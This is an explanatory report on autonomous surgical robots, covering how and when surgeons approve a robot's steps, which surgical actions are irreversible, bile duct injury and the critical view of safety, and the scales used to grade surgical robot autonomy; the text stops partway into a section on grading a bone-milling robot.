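# Autonomous surgical robots: levels of autonomy and step-by-step approval

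## What does it mean for a surgeon to approve a robot's step?

A surgical robot is a motor-driven machine that holds instruments and moves them in or against a patient's body. Surgeons have used these robots since the mid-1980s, and Medical Brief, a medical news site, puts the number of robotic procedures in 2024 at about 2.7 million. In most robotic surgery, the surgeon steers every movement. But some robots carry out part of the work themselves, and research laboratories are building others that also determine what to do next. The surgeon has to approve these robots' work at a specific moment and for a specific part of the operation, and both the timing and the size of that part matter a good deal.

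### Steered, programmed and autonomous robots

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a camera picture, and the robot reproduces the surgeon's hand movements inside the patient. The best-known example is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Yip and Das explain in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) that software converts the motion of the surgeon's hand into the motion of the robot's many joints, and that the surgeon never sees this conversion. But the robot stays still until the surgeon moves. The surgeon decides on each movement by making it, so there is no separate step to approve.

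News coverage often obscures the surgeon's role in controlling a robot. In July 2026, engineers and surgeons in San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from two live animals. Curl (2026) covered the story under the title *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, though the line directly below it says that surgeons controlled the robots remotely. A human surgeon also assisted in one of the two operations, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*.

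A second kind of robot runs a fixed program. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) gives the example of laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the laser then cuts a flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Robots that mill bone for joint implants work on the same principle. Ji Woong Kim, a robotics researcher quoted in TagTeam's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, compares such programs to those that control welding arms in car factories. Fixed programs suit bone because it keeps its shape, so a plan drawn on a scan still fits the patient during surgery. They suit the bowel, liver and kidney less well because these organs shift when an instrument touches them and change shape when it cuts.

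In the sense that matters most for approval, an autonomous robot forms or revises its plan during the operation, using data from its sensors. Gumbs and colleagues use the word more broadly. They rate the laser and the bone mill as highly autonomous because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue, though they grant that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. Others reserve the word for machines that adapt. A surgeon can in principle inspect all of a fixed program before the first cut, but not all of an adaptive robot's plan, because part of it has not been worked out yet.

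Nearly all current research of this kind aims at supervised autonomy, in which the robot plans or acts by itself while a clinician watches and can approve, correct or stop it. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026), which tested a two-armed robot on bleeding spleen tissue outside the body, treats supervised autonomy as a necessary stage toward robots that could control bleeding when no surgeon is available. Shared control falls between steering a robot and supervising it, because the person and the machine move the same tool at the same time. Yip and Das give the example of an eye surgery robot that follows the surgeon's hand but pushes back against its tremor. Researchers also grade autonomy on a numbered scale, usually from 0 to 5.

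### An operation in pieces

Three operations recur in research on autonomous surgery. An anastomosis joins two open ends of bowel with stitches close enough together to prevent leaks, typically after the surgeon has removed a diseased section between them. *ArthroCut* (2026), a paper on robotic knee surgery, lists the STAR robot's work on anastomosis in pigs among the field's landmarks. A cholecystectomy removes the gallbladder, the small sac under the liver that stores bile, mostly because of gallstones. *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* reports more than 750,000 of these operations a year in the United States. A partial nephrectomy cuts a tumour out of a kidney together with a thin rim of healthy tissue, called the margin.

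Gallbladder removal is the clearest example of how an operation can be broken into smaller units. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* (Mlambo, Shields and colleagues, 2025) divides ten robotic operations into nested levels so that people labelling surgical videos can agree on what happens when. Each procedure has broad phases, such as exposure, dissection and extraction. The dissection phase of a gallbladder removal has two steps, in which the surgeon clears the triangle of Calot, the small area where the gallbladder's duct and artery run, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. Clearing the triangle takes three tasks: freeing the duct, freeing the artery, and separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the tissue that ties it to the liver. The surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery only after completing all three.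 Robotics papers tend to call any such piece a subtask. The smallest units are single motions, such as closing a gripper or pushing a needle through, which Yip and Das call surgemes.

Mlambo and colleagues define the start and end of each piece by contact between a tool and tissue. For example, peeling the gallbladder off the liver begins when the surgeon first touches the gallbladder with a dissecting tool, intending to peel it off. This definition works for a person watching a video, who can usually guess the intent. But a robot that is supposed to pause before a step needs a boundary that its sensors can detect or that its plan marks.

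Experts also don't agree on where one step ends and the next begins. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* lists eight phases, from inserting the access tubes to taking the gallbladder out, with clipping and cutting as the fourth. *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* lists seven and notes that phase definitions are not standardized. SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins University robot system that learned from videos of surgeons, performs 17 tasks in sequence, including identifying the duct and artery, placing clips and cutting, as Nordqvist reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

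"The surgeon approves each step" can describe very different arrangements, depending on what counts as a step. Surgeons use the word for a stretch of work that has its own aim and contains many motions, while an engineer designing a confirmation button may use it for placing one clip. If the surgeon approves "clip and cut the duct" once, that approval covers the robot's judgement about which tube is the duct, the position of every clip, and the cut. If the surgeon approves each action separately, they can check the first clip before allowing the second, and both clips before allowing the cut.

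### Where the surgeon's yes or no comes in

Yip and Das break automated surgery into three stages: gathering information, making a plan, and carrying it out. On soft tissue, a robot also has to monitor the result and repeat the stages, because the plan goes out of date as the tissue moves.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of such a loop in kidney surgery. A depth camera captures the visible surface of the kidney. A neural network, trained on simulated cuts into a model of that particular kidney, infers where the tumour, the margin and the healthy tissue lie underneath. Software plans the next cutting path, and a person checks it. One robot arm then pulls tissue aside with a vacuum gripper while the other cuts with an electrosurgical tool, which uses electric current, and the camera takes a new picture.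 In tests on phantoms, artificial kidneys cast in hydrogel from patients' scans, the robot removed eight tumours in a row with 77 cuts and left no tumour at any cut surface.

A person can hold authority over a loop like this in five main ways, and many systems combine several.

In plan approval, the clinician sees the whole plan, such as a row of stitches or a cutting path, and accepts it before the robot begins. Surgeons already check plans for bone-milling and radiation robots this way. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for future robots that thread catheters through blood vessels. The system would plan one subtask, and a clinician would review the plan before the system carried it out under close supervision. Approval at this point can prevent a badly planned operation, but it leaves the machine to handle the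 execution and any changes after approval. Kilmer and colleagues therefore put a human check on every updated plan instead of one check at the start.

The clinician's approval is also only as reliable as the picture used to judge the plan. In the kidney system, the robot infers the tumour's position for that picture because margin tissue gradually hides the tumour from view. The network placed the tumour's centre about 2.1 millimetres off on average, which is tolerable with an intended margin of 6 millimetres. But if the network were badly wrong on some occasion, the screen would still show a cutting path at a safe distance from the tumour as drawn, and a careful reviewer with no other source of information could approve it in good faith.

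Step confirmation comes later, immediately before a single action. The robot waits with the needle in position, for example, or with the jaws of the clip applier around the duct. The clinician can check the real instrument against the real tissue, which isn't possible when approving a plan, and can prevent that action. The robot still controls how the action is carried out once it starts, and usually also chooses which action to propose.

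Approving each step takes time. The kidney robot made between nine and ten cuts per tumour, so confirming each one would add about that many waits. In a real partial nephrectomy, the surgeon has often clamped the kidney's blood supply, and each wait then lengthens the time the organ goes without blood. Kilmer and colleagues note that surgeons already tend to skip repeated ultrasound during the deep part of the dissection, partly because changing instruments takes too long.

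Hold-to-run control works during execution. The robot moves only while a person keeps a pedal or button pressed, and it stops when they release it. The robot still determines the route, speed and aim. If the surgeon turns away to deal with something else and lifts their foot, the control prevents unattended motion without anyone having to diagnose a problem. But a surgeon can also keep the pedal down out of habit, in which case a pressed pedal shows little more than that someone was present.

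The power to stop applies at the same stage, but the default is reversed, so the robot carries on unless somebody intervenes. To prevent harm, the clinician has to notice a problem, judge it serious, and react before the instrument does the damage. This is realistic during a slow dissection but much less so when a clip closes in a fraction of a second. Stopping does not undo what the robot has already done. Designers also have to consider what "stopped" means for each tool, because halting an electrosurgical tip in contact with tissue helps little if the current stays on.

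In a robot-initiated request, the robot halts during monitoring, or before an action it rates as doubtful, and asks for a decision or for a person to take over. Yang and colleagues want catheter robots under remote supervision to pause when they detect a fault, and add that local staff would need training in how and when to intervene. A good request means the clinician doesn't have to watch a screen for an hour, and it can draw on signals a person lacks, such as a force reading at the tip of the instrument. But requests can prevent only the failures that the robot's checks recognize. If the robot mistakes another tube for the gallbladder's duct and its checks don't detect the error, it won't ask for help. Engineers therefore count both missed failures, when the robot doesn't ask although it is about to fail, and false alarms, when it asks although it would have succeeded.

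The five arrangements differ in what happens when the clinician does nothing. The robot does not move under plan approval, step confirmation or hold-to-run control, but it continues under the other two. Describing a system only as having "a human in the loop" omits this difference, which is probably what a patient would most want to know.

### Late 2026: steered in hospitals, autonomous in laboratories

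Most hospital robots are still teleoperated. On the da Vinci systems, Nordqvist writes, the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from the console and stays responsible for the operation. The Toumai robot from Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, which was cleared for sale in the European Union in June 2026, is also teleoperated, as Chen reports in *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod* (2026). The same robot can also run under AI control. In December 2025, MedBot put an AI model in control of a Toumai, which removed the gallbladder of a live pig. It completed 88 per cent of the steps at the first attempt and corrected itself on the rest, according to Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig*. Quast adds in *No Hands on Deck* that the company has no approval to use that system on people.

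Autonomous surgery on soft tissue remains experimental, and the experiments differ in how closely they resemble surgery on a patient. SRT-H operated on eight gallbladders ex vivo (outside a living body), so there was no bleeding or breathing. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported a system that pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot that learned from recordings of surgeons' hand-held instruments and completed appendix removals in three of four live rabbits. Tumour removal is at an earlier stage, and the kidney robot has been tested only on phantoms.

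The closest thing to a human trial took place in October 2025, when ten patients had cataract surgery (replacement of the eye's clouded lens) with Polaris, a robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) reports no adverse events and describes a surgeon controlling the instruments from a cockpit. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that the surgeon, Uday Devgan, fully controlled the robot in five of the operations and combined control with supervision in the other five. Devgan compares pure supervision, which is the goal, to sitting in a Tesla on autopilot. In his own account, CataractCoach's *World's First Robotic Cataract Surgery* (2025), the surgeon remains the decision-maker, and the device is investigational and not approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. None of the three accounts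 specifies which movements the robot made under supervision, or whether Devgan confirmed them one by one, held a control down, or watched with a hand near the stop button.

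## Which surgical actions cannot be undone?

Confirming every action would slow an operation badly, so designers need a rule for choosing the few that require approval. The obvious criterion is irreversibility, which would let the robot move freely but require approval before it cuts or sutures. It is only about half correct to assume, as this rule does, that cuts and sutures cannot be undone and that almost everything else is harmless to try.

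*Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) sorts an assembly robot's actions into those it can always reverse, those it can reverse only after carrying them out forwards, and those it can never reverse. For instance, a robot can return to an arbitrary starting point only if it has left that point and recorded its position. But these categories describe the robot's motion, and a gripper that has torn the bowel can retrace its path perfectly without repairing the tear. In surgery, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect on the patient during the operation, or can do so only by causing further harm.

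### From moving a camera to cutting a tumour

Moving the camera comes closest to being fully reversible. The robot can move it back in a second or two, and the patient is no worse off unless the shaft pressed on tissue along the way.

Grasping is reversible up to a certain force. A robot that holds the gallbladder gently can let go and leave at most a faint mark, but if it pulls too hard, the wall tears and bile spills, and the team has to rinse the abdomen and close or work around the hole. The gripper may receive the same command in both cases, so labeling that command "reversible" would sometimes be wrong.

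Sutures are easier to undo than is often claimed. A surgeon can cut a badly placed stitch, pull out the thread and sew again within about a minute, and operators of the STAR bowel-stitching robot corrected some of its stitches. But the needle hole remains, and each new pass slightly injures the tissue edge that has to hold the next stitch. Once the surgeon has closed the abdomen, removing an internal stitch takes another operation.

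A clip is a small metal or plastic clamp that squeezes a tube shut. Surgeons can usually remove one while the instruments are still in place, but it may already have crushed the tube's wall. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Way, Stewart and colleagues analysed 252 injuries to the ducts that carry bile from the liver. In 22 per cent of them, the surgeon had damaged the side of the duct, usually with clips and heat together, and the duct later narrowed or leaked.

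A surgeon who cuts through a bile duct can often restore the flow of bile but not the original duct. *Strategies for Management of Bile Duct Injury during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Aoki, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2001) describes ten injuries of varying severity. Surgeons found six during the operation, and the repairs ranged from retying a small duct to joining the main duct to the bowel. Two of the ten were burns from electrosurgical tools. Burned tissue does not recover when the current stops, and heat can spread past the edge of the visible burn. A surgeon who notices the damage can cut out the dead part and sew, but a burned duct may look intact and leak days later.

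A surgeon cannot put milled bone back. The surgeon can fill an overcut with graft, cement or a larger implant, usually in the same operation, but the joint will be less natural. Yet bone milling is one of the tasks that surgeons have been most willing to give to a programmed machine. Cutting into a tumour is worse, because the cut may release cancer cells that no instrument can collect. The surgeon can still take a wider margin, which removes more healthy tissue, but may learn from the pathologist only days later that some tumour remained.

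### Four properties behind one word

People who call an action irreversible often also mean that the harm is severe, that nobody can see the error as it happens, or that there is no time to react. An ordinary surgical event can have some of these properties without the others.

| Event | Can the team reverse it? | Harm if nobody acts | Visible at the time? | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the skin | No, it heals with a scar | Slight, if the surgeon closes it | Yes | Ample |
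| Clamping the kidney's artery | Yes, by opening the clamp | Loss of kidney function | Yes | Minutes |
| Tearing a large artery | They can repair it and replace blood | Possibly death | Usually | Seconds to minutes |
| Scorching the side of a bile duct | No | A leak or a narrowed duct | Often not | Hours or days, if anyone suspects it |
| Cutting the main bile duct by mistake | No, they can only reconstruct it | Severe illness, sometimes death | In a minority of cases | Long enough to limit further damage, if anyone notices |

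Clamping is fully reversible, but it needs close attention because the harm grows for as long as the clamp stays on. A skin incision needs very little attention, even though it is permanent. When a duct is scorched, there is plenty of time to act but nobody knows to do so, so a stop button would not help, though a sensor that measured tissue temperature might.

### The cystic duct

In gallbladder removal, the surgeon makes a harmless permanent cut close to where the same cut would be disastrous. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. The cystic duct branches off to the gallbladder, and below that junction the main duct is called the common bile duct and continues to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips the cystic duct closed and cuts it. This cut never needs to be reversed, because bile can reach the bowel without passing through the gallbladder. If the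 surgeon uses the same tool and motion a short distance away to cut the common bile duct, the cut is just as irreversible, but the liver loses its normal outlet for bile.

Way and colleagues analysed 252 operations to explain how trained surgeons come to injure a bile duct. In 61 per cent of them, the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct, deliberately cut it and removed a piece. Scar-like tissue held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct. As the surgeon cleared tissue from the common duct, it began to move with the gallbladder, which made it look more and more like the cystic duct. The paper attributes 97 per cent of all the injuries to misperception and 3 per cent to poor technique. Its definitions favour this result, because any deliberate cut through a misidentified duct counted as misperception, but the surgeons' own notes also support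 it. In 188 operations the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury, and in only 15 did the surgeon notice early enough to limit it.

Surgeons often did not correct the mistake even when they had extra information. In 60 of these operations, the surgeon took a routine cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts filled with dye. The injury showed on 43 of the images, but surgeons read only nine of those correctly.

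The reported rate of such injuries depends on how they are defined. *Safe Cholecystectomy Multi-Society Practice Guideline* (Brunt, Deziel and colleagues) puts major injuries at 0.15 to 0.36 per cent of operations, and all biliary complications, including leaks, at about 1.5 per cent. A major-injury rate of 0.3 per cent means between 2,300 and 3,000 injured patients a year in the United States. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives rates of 0.1 per cent for planned keyhole operations and 0.3 per cent for emergencies. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found a rate of 0.72 per cent with robotic assistance and 0.23 per cent without it among older American patients. A surgeon interviewed in *Critical View of Safety Minimizes Risk of Bile Duct Injury* (Peregrin, 2025) suspects that surgeons choose the robot for the hardest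 gallbladders. That can't fully explain the difference, because the rate was also about three times as high with robotic assistance among low-risk patients.

The harm varies just as much. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, doctors increasingly treat small leaks without surgery or through an endoscope, while a divided main duct needs complex reconstruction, most often by joining the remaining duct to a loop of small bowel. In one series cited in the guideline by Brunt and colleagues, specialists succeeded in 90.5 per cent of repairs and the original surgeons in 20.9 per cent. The guideline panel distrusts such comparisons because specialist centres mostly see the original surgeons' failures. Patients may later have repeated infections, a narrowed duct or liver failure. Peregrin reports long-term mortality as high as 20.8 per cent, 8.8 per cent above the expected rate, but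 what looks like the same result appears in the guideline as an 8.8-fold increase.

### The critical view of safety

In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues proposed the critical view of safety, a test to prevent this mistake. To meet its three criteria, the surgeon clears fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle (roughly the triangle of Calot extended up to the underside of the liver), separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and checks that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. These should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. If the surgeon has been working on the common duct by mistake, this dissection should expose something that doesn't fit, such as another duct running up towards the liver.

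The test therefore requires more than a careful look. A surgeon under the illusion that Way and colleagues describe could study the same view for a minute and reach the same wrong answer. Most of the protection probably comes from clearing the triangle, which changes what the surgeon sees.

Brunt and colleagues also suggest that surgeons pause briefly before the first clip to confirm the view mentally. Brunt told Peregrin that surgeons should pause more often "before you burn your bridges". A team goes through a surgical checklist aloud, but this pause involves only the surgeon, who may already be mistaken. The guideline panel found two studies on the question, neither with data on injuries, and based its suggestion on expert opinion alone.

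*Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* estimates that surgeons cannot obtain the view in around 10 per cent of cases, and treats a failed attempt as a sign of a truly difficult gallbladder. The surgeon can then say no and remove only part of the gallbladder, staying away from the ducts. In the keyhole series that Brunt and colleagues pooled, this approach led to one bile duct injury in 657 patients but to bile leaks in 161 of 580. The surgeon accepts a common complication that doctors can usually treat to avoid a rare one that may last for life.

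### Do surgeons obtain the view, and does it help?

Surgeons often proceed without the critical view of safety. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* examined videos from Sichuan in China and found the full view in 18 per cent of operations on uninflamed gallbladders and 10 per cent on inflamed ones. Of 105 surgeons who answered a questionnaire, five knew all three criteria. A Tel Aviv hospital that had already run a campaign to improve the practice did far better. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) had three experts review 279 videos, and the majority judged the view adequate in 74 per cent.

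The same study compared the videos with the surgeons' written reports. In 72 operations the experts judged the view inadequate, but in 59 of those the surgeon's report recorded it as achieved. Some of these mismatches may come from how reports are written, since templates can record success by default and surgeons have legal reasons to write that they followed the rule. Still, a hospital that relied on surgeons' own statements would have caught at most 13 of the 72 failures.

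Whether the view prevents injuries is harder to establish. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues state in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (2025) that it prevents over 97 per cent of major injuries when surgeons perform it properly. The broader evidence doesn't support a number like that. Brunt and colleagues pooled four studies and estimated two injuries per million operations with the view, against 1.5 per thousand with an older method of finding the duct. But the four studies covered only 5,446 operations, so even if none had led to an injury, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,800. The panel also rated the comparison at high risk of bias.

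Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, reviewed 31 studies with 6.5 million operations and found no statistical link between the view and fewer injuries. This is weak evidence against the method, because only four studies addressed the question, and those that compared methods had too few injuries to show a difference. Case reviews are more encouraging. In one that the guideline cites, the full view appeared in none of 11 videos of bile duct injuries, but in 72 per cent of operations without complications. Difficult anatomy could explain part of that gap, since it blocks the view and makes injury more likely. Given how the injuries happen, the method probably reduces them, but nobody has measured by how much.

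### Software that checks the view

An independent check before the first clip could help if surgeons misjudge the view. The surgical society SAGES organized a competition to build such a check, and Alapatt and colleagues report that it gathered 1,000 videos from 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the first clip. Qualified human judges were hard to find, as only 27 of 67 candidates passed an exam that required 75 per cent agreement with expert ratings. Three raters then scored each video, and a majority judged the view adequate in 267.

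In Tel Aviv, Dayan and colleagues tested commercial software that assesses the same three criteria. It wrongly passed 10 of the 72 inadequate views, far fewer than the surgeons' reports did, but it also rejected 63 of the 207 adequate ones. Its overall agreement with the experts was 73.8 per cent, the same as the written reports'. This figure counts both kinds of error equally, although they matter very differently in a check before an irreversible cut.

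Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, looked at how such software should decide. Their program either confirms the view or asks the surgeon to verify it. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the program wrongly confirms, say, 10 per cent of inadequate views on average. Xiang and colleagues show that the errors then collect in disputed videos, which one of three experts passed and the majority failed. Disputed videos made up 27 per cent of the inadequate ones in the training data, so the average works out as follows:

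0.10 = 0.27 × (error rate on disputed videos) + 0.73 × (error rate on clear failures)

If the program wrongly confirms 6 per cent of the clear failures, its error rate on disputed videos is 21 per cent. If engineers reduce the first figure to 3 per cent while the average error rate stays at 10 per cent, the rate on disputed videos rises to 29 per cent. A program that improves on clear failures can thus become more likely to wrongly reassure a surgeon about disputed videos, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

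With the usual threshold, the program wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed views in the 300 test videos. With a stricter threshold, which caps the error rate for disputed videos separately, it wrongly confirmed 2. But the share of adequate views confirmed on time fell from 35 to 10 per cent, and about half of all confirmations were still of inadequate views. A surgeon asked to verify nine out of ten good views would probably soon start to ignore the program.

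General-purpose models that process both images and text have a related weakness. In *Sum-of-Checks*, You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) split the judgement into small questions for these models, which were reliable on whether a tool blocked the view but inconsistent on the anatomy used to decide whether to cut. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 review, reports that almost all tests of such software come from planned operations on largely uninflamed gallbladders, where surgeons need the least help. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) examined 39 studies of anatomy and safety software in detail. Six had reached prospective tests in operating rooms, and none had shown a reduction in bile duct injuries.

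### Where approval belongs

Irreversibility does settle one thing: for a cut that could do serious harm, the decision has to come before the cut.

Severity is a better filter than permanence for deciding which actions a robot should ask the surgeon about. Peeling a gallbladder off the liver takes many small cuts and burns, all permanent and most trivial. If the robot asked about each one, the surgeon would be answering by habit by the time it asked about the duct. Filtering by severity also includes serious but reversible actions, such as clamping an artery.

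It also doesn't settle how long before the action the approval should come. Approval before the first cut works for bone milling, but a duct can be identified clearly only after dissection, so approving its clipping that early would rest on a guess. Waiting until the clip is in position is also risky. In the videotapes that Way and colleagues studied, the dissection had started in the wrong place, and by the time of the clip the surgeon had spent many minutes making the wrong duct look like the right one. A robot could do the same and then show its supervisor a convincing image of the wrong duct. It would be safer for the robot to show that it has met each of the three criteria, and for the supervisor to check them before it places the first clip, while it can still back out.

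## What do the levels of surgical autonomy say about who decides?

Engineers have tried to use a single number, usually from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (the robot operates alone), to tell surgeons which decisions a robot leaves to people. The number gives a rough idea of how much the robot does, but it is a poor guide to when a person has to approve something. Reviewers have also graded the same kind of robot anywhere from 0 to 4.

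### From undersea arms to the operating room

The best-known scale of automation comes from a study of remotely operated arms for jobs on the seabed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

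At level 1 of their scale, the person does all the thinking and the computer at most carries out finished instructions. From levels 2 to 4, the computer moves from offering options to recommending one, which the person can ignore. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and tells the person early enough to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

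At level 5 the robot waits for the surgeon to confirm each step, while at level 6 it proceeds unless the surgeon stops it. The two levels can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose a robot has a clip around the cystic duct, the display reads "placing clip", and the surgeon has turned away to talk to the anaesthetist. A level 5 robot would wait, but a level 6 robot would close the clip. None of the main surgical scales gives these two arrangements separate levels.

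Those scales were modeled on the ones for self-driving cars instead. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, pointed out that road vehicles had defined levels of automation while medical robots had none, and proposed six. They wrote their two-page editorial to stimulate discussion, with a few sentences on each level, but it became the standard. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still treats it as the field's main reference. Haidegger (2019), in *Autonomy for Surgical Robots*, adapted the levels to the safety standards then emerging. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, revised them again with advice from surgeons and named the result Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics, or LASR.

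| Level | Yang's scale (2017) | Haidegger's scale (2019) | LASR scale (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | The surgeon plans, chooses, performs and monitors everything | There is no robot |
| 1 | The robot guides or assists, and the surgeon keeps continuous control | The robot handles low-level functions, such as filtering out tremor | The surgeon directly controls every movement, and the robot steadies or restricts it |
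| 2 | The surgeon starts a task, watches the robot do it and intervenes if needed | The robot completes single tasks, such as drilling bone or closing a wound | The surgeon picks a preprogrammed action and supplies the details it needs |
| 3 | The robot devises strategies, and the surgeon selects or approves one | The robot completes large parts of the operation, and the surgeon supervises all of it | The robot proposes plans for this patient, and the surgeon selects or revises one before the robot carries it out |
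| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot performs the whole procedure from an approved plan, and the surgeon can only stop it | The robot chooses the best plan, and the surgeon approves it and supervises |
| 5 | The robot performs the whole operation without a person | The robot copes with all conditions, including some that would defeat the best surgeon | The robot plans and operates without approval, though a surgeon may still step in |

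The biggest change for the surgeon comes between levels 1 and 2, when approval first becomes a separate event. Yang and colleagues describe this change as a move from continuous to discrete control, in which the surgeon gives a command and the robot carries it out.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. The teleoperated da Vinci is a level 0 robot on Yang's scale and a level 1 robot on the other two. Level 3 is more confusing because Yang and colleagues write that a robot at this level can perform a task without close oversight, while Haidegger has a person supervising every action. Haidegger calls the level "supervised autonomy", a term that most researchers use more broadly. A hospital told only that a robot is "level 3" would not know whether the surgeon had to watch it constantly.

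### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical devices, prepared the technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) with robotics experts from the standards body ISO. The report breaks a task into four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The degree of autonomy depends on how the person and the machine share these functions.

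In the simplest version, either the person or the machine performs each of four functions (generating plans, selecting one, executing it and monitoring), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to divide the work. Counting only the machine's functions gives five possible scores, from 0 to 4, and six different divisions score 2. In one of them, the robot generates plans and executes the one that the surgeon selects, while the surgeon monitors. In another, the surgeon generates the plans, software selects one, the surgeon executes it, and the software monitors. Both score 2, so the score doesn't show whether the surgeon or the software chooses the plan.

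An older experiment suggests that it matters which function the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested people on a fast-changing control task unrelated to surgery. People and software did significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the software selected the option, people had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. At level 3 of the LASR scale, the surgeon may revise the robot's proposals, which comes close to generating options jointly. Performance may not suffer in the same way in surgery, though, because a surgeon can often study a plan for as long as necessary before the operation.

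The IEC report describes three ways to turn the four functions into a grade: a verbal description, a yes-or-no assignment and a weighted score. It uses six devices as examples, including a teleoperated surgical robot, a walking exoskeleton and an automated defibrillator. Its writers had hoped to use the degree of autonomy to distinguish medical robots from other medical equipment, but gave up when they realized that many ordinary devices also have some autonomy.

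### Forty-nine robots

Lee and colleagues applied their scale to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They searched three FDA databases for 2015 to 2023 and screened 37,981 records after removing duplicates. They read 6,445 documents in full, of which 1,620 described a total of 49 different robots. Fifteen of the 49 had first been cleared before 2015 and had since gained new functions.

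Of the 49 robots, 42 (86 per cent) were at level 1, four (8 per cent) at level 2 and three (6 per cent) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. The four at level 2 were the Senhance, a keyhole surgery robot with automated camera control; the CorPath GRX, which steers instruments through blood vessels; the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet; and the TMINI, a hand-held tool for knee surgery. The three at level 3, none of which cuts or sews an internal organ, were the TSolution One, which mills bone; the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which positions needles for prostate biopsies; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

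The 86 per cent figure depends partly on the scale. LASR reserves level 0 for devices without a robot, so the review could not have put any robot there. On Yang's scale, many of the 42 robots would drop to level 0 because they only reproduce the surgeon's movements. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, uses Yang's levels and describes commercial surgical robots as still "solidly resting at Level-0". Much of the difference between the two statements comes from how the levels are defined, though readers could easily mistake it for progress.

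Other choices also affect the count. Lee and colleagues excluded radiation and focused-ultrasound robots because these make no incision, which removed the CyberKnife, a radiation robot that other reviewers place at level 2 or 3. A single researcher screened the records and identified the robots, and with only seven machines above level 1, reclassifying one noticeably changes the results. Moving the TSolution One down to level 2, for example, would reduce the level 3 share from 6 to 4 per cent. The review also counts designs rather than operations, so the da Vinci and a hair-transplant robot each count once, however many patients they have treated.

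No newer count seems to have replaced this one. The August 2026 review on reinforcement learning relies on it, and *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, also describes robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. The figures still in use therefore omit robots cleared in the past three years. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, repeats that 6 per cent of systems have reached level 3 but gives suturing and tissue manipulation as examples of what they can do. Those examples would mislead a reader, because the level 3 robots actually mill bone, aim biopsy needles and collect hair.

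### Grading a bone-milling robot

Bone milling, in which the robot follows a plan that the surgeon has accepted, shows how far apart the grades can be.

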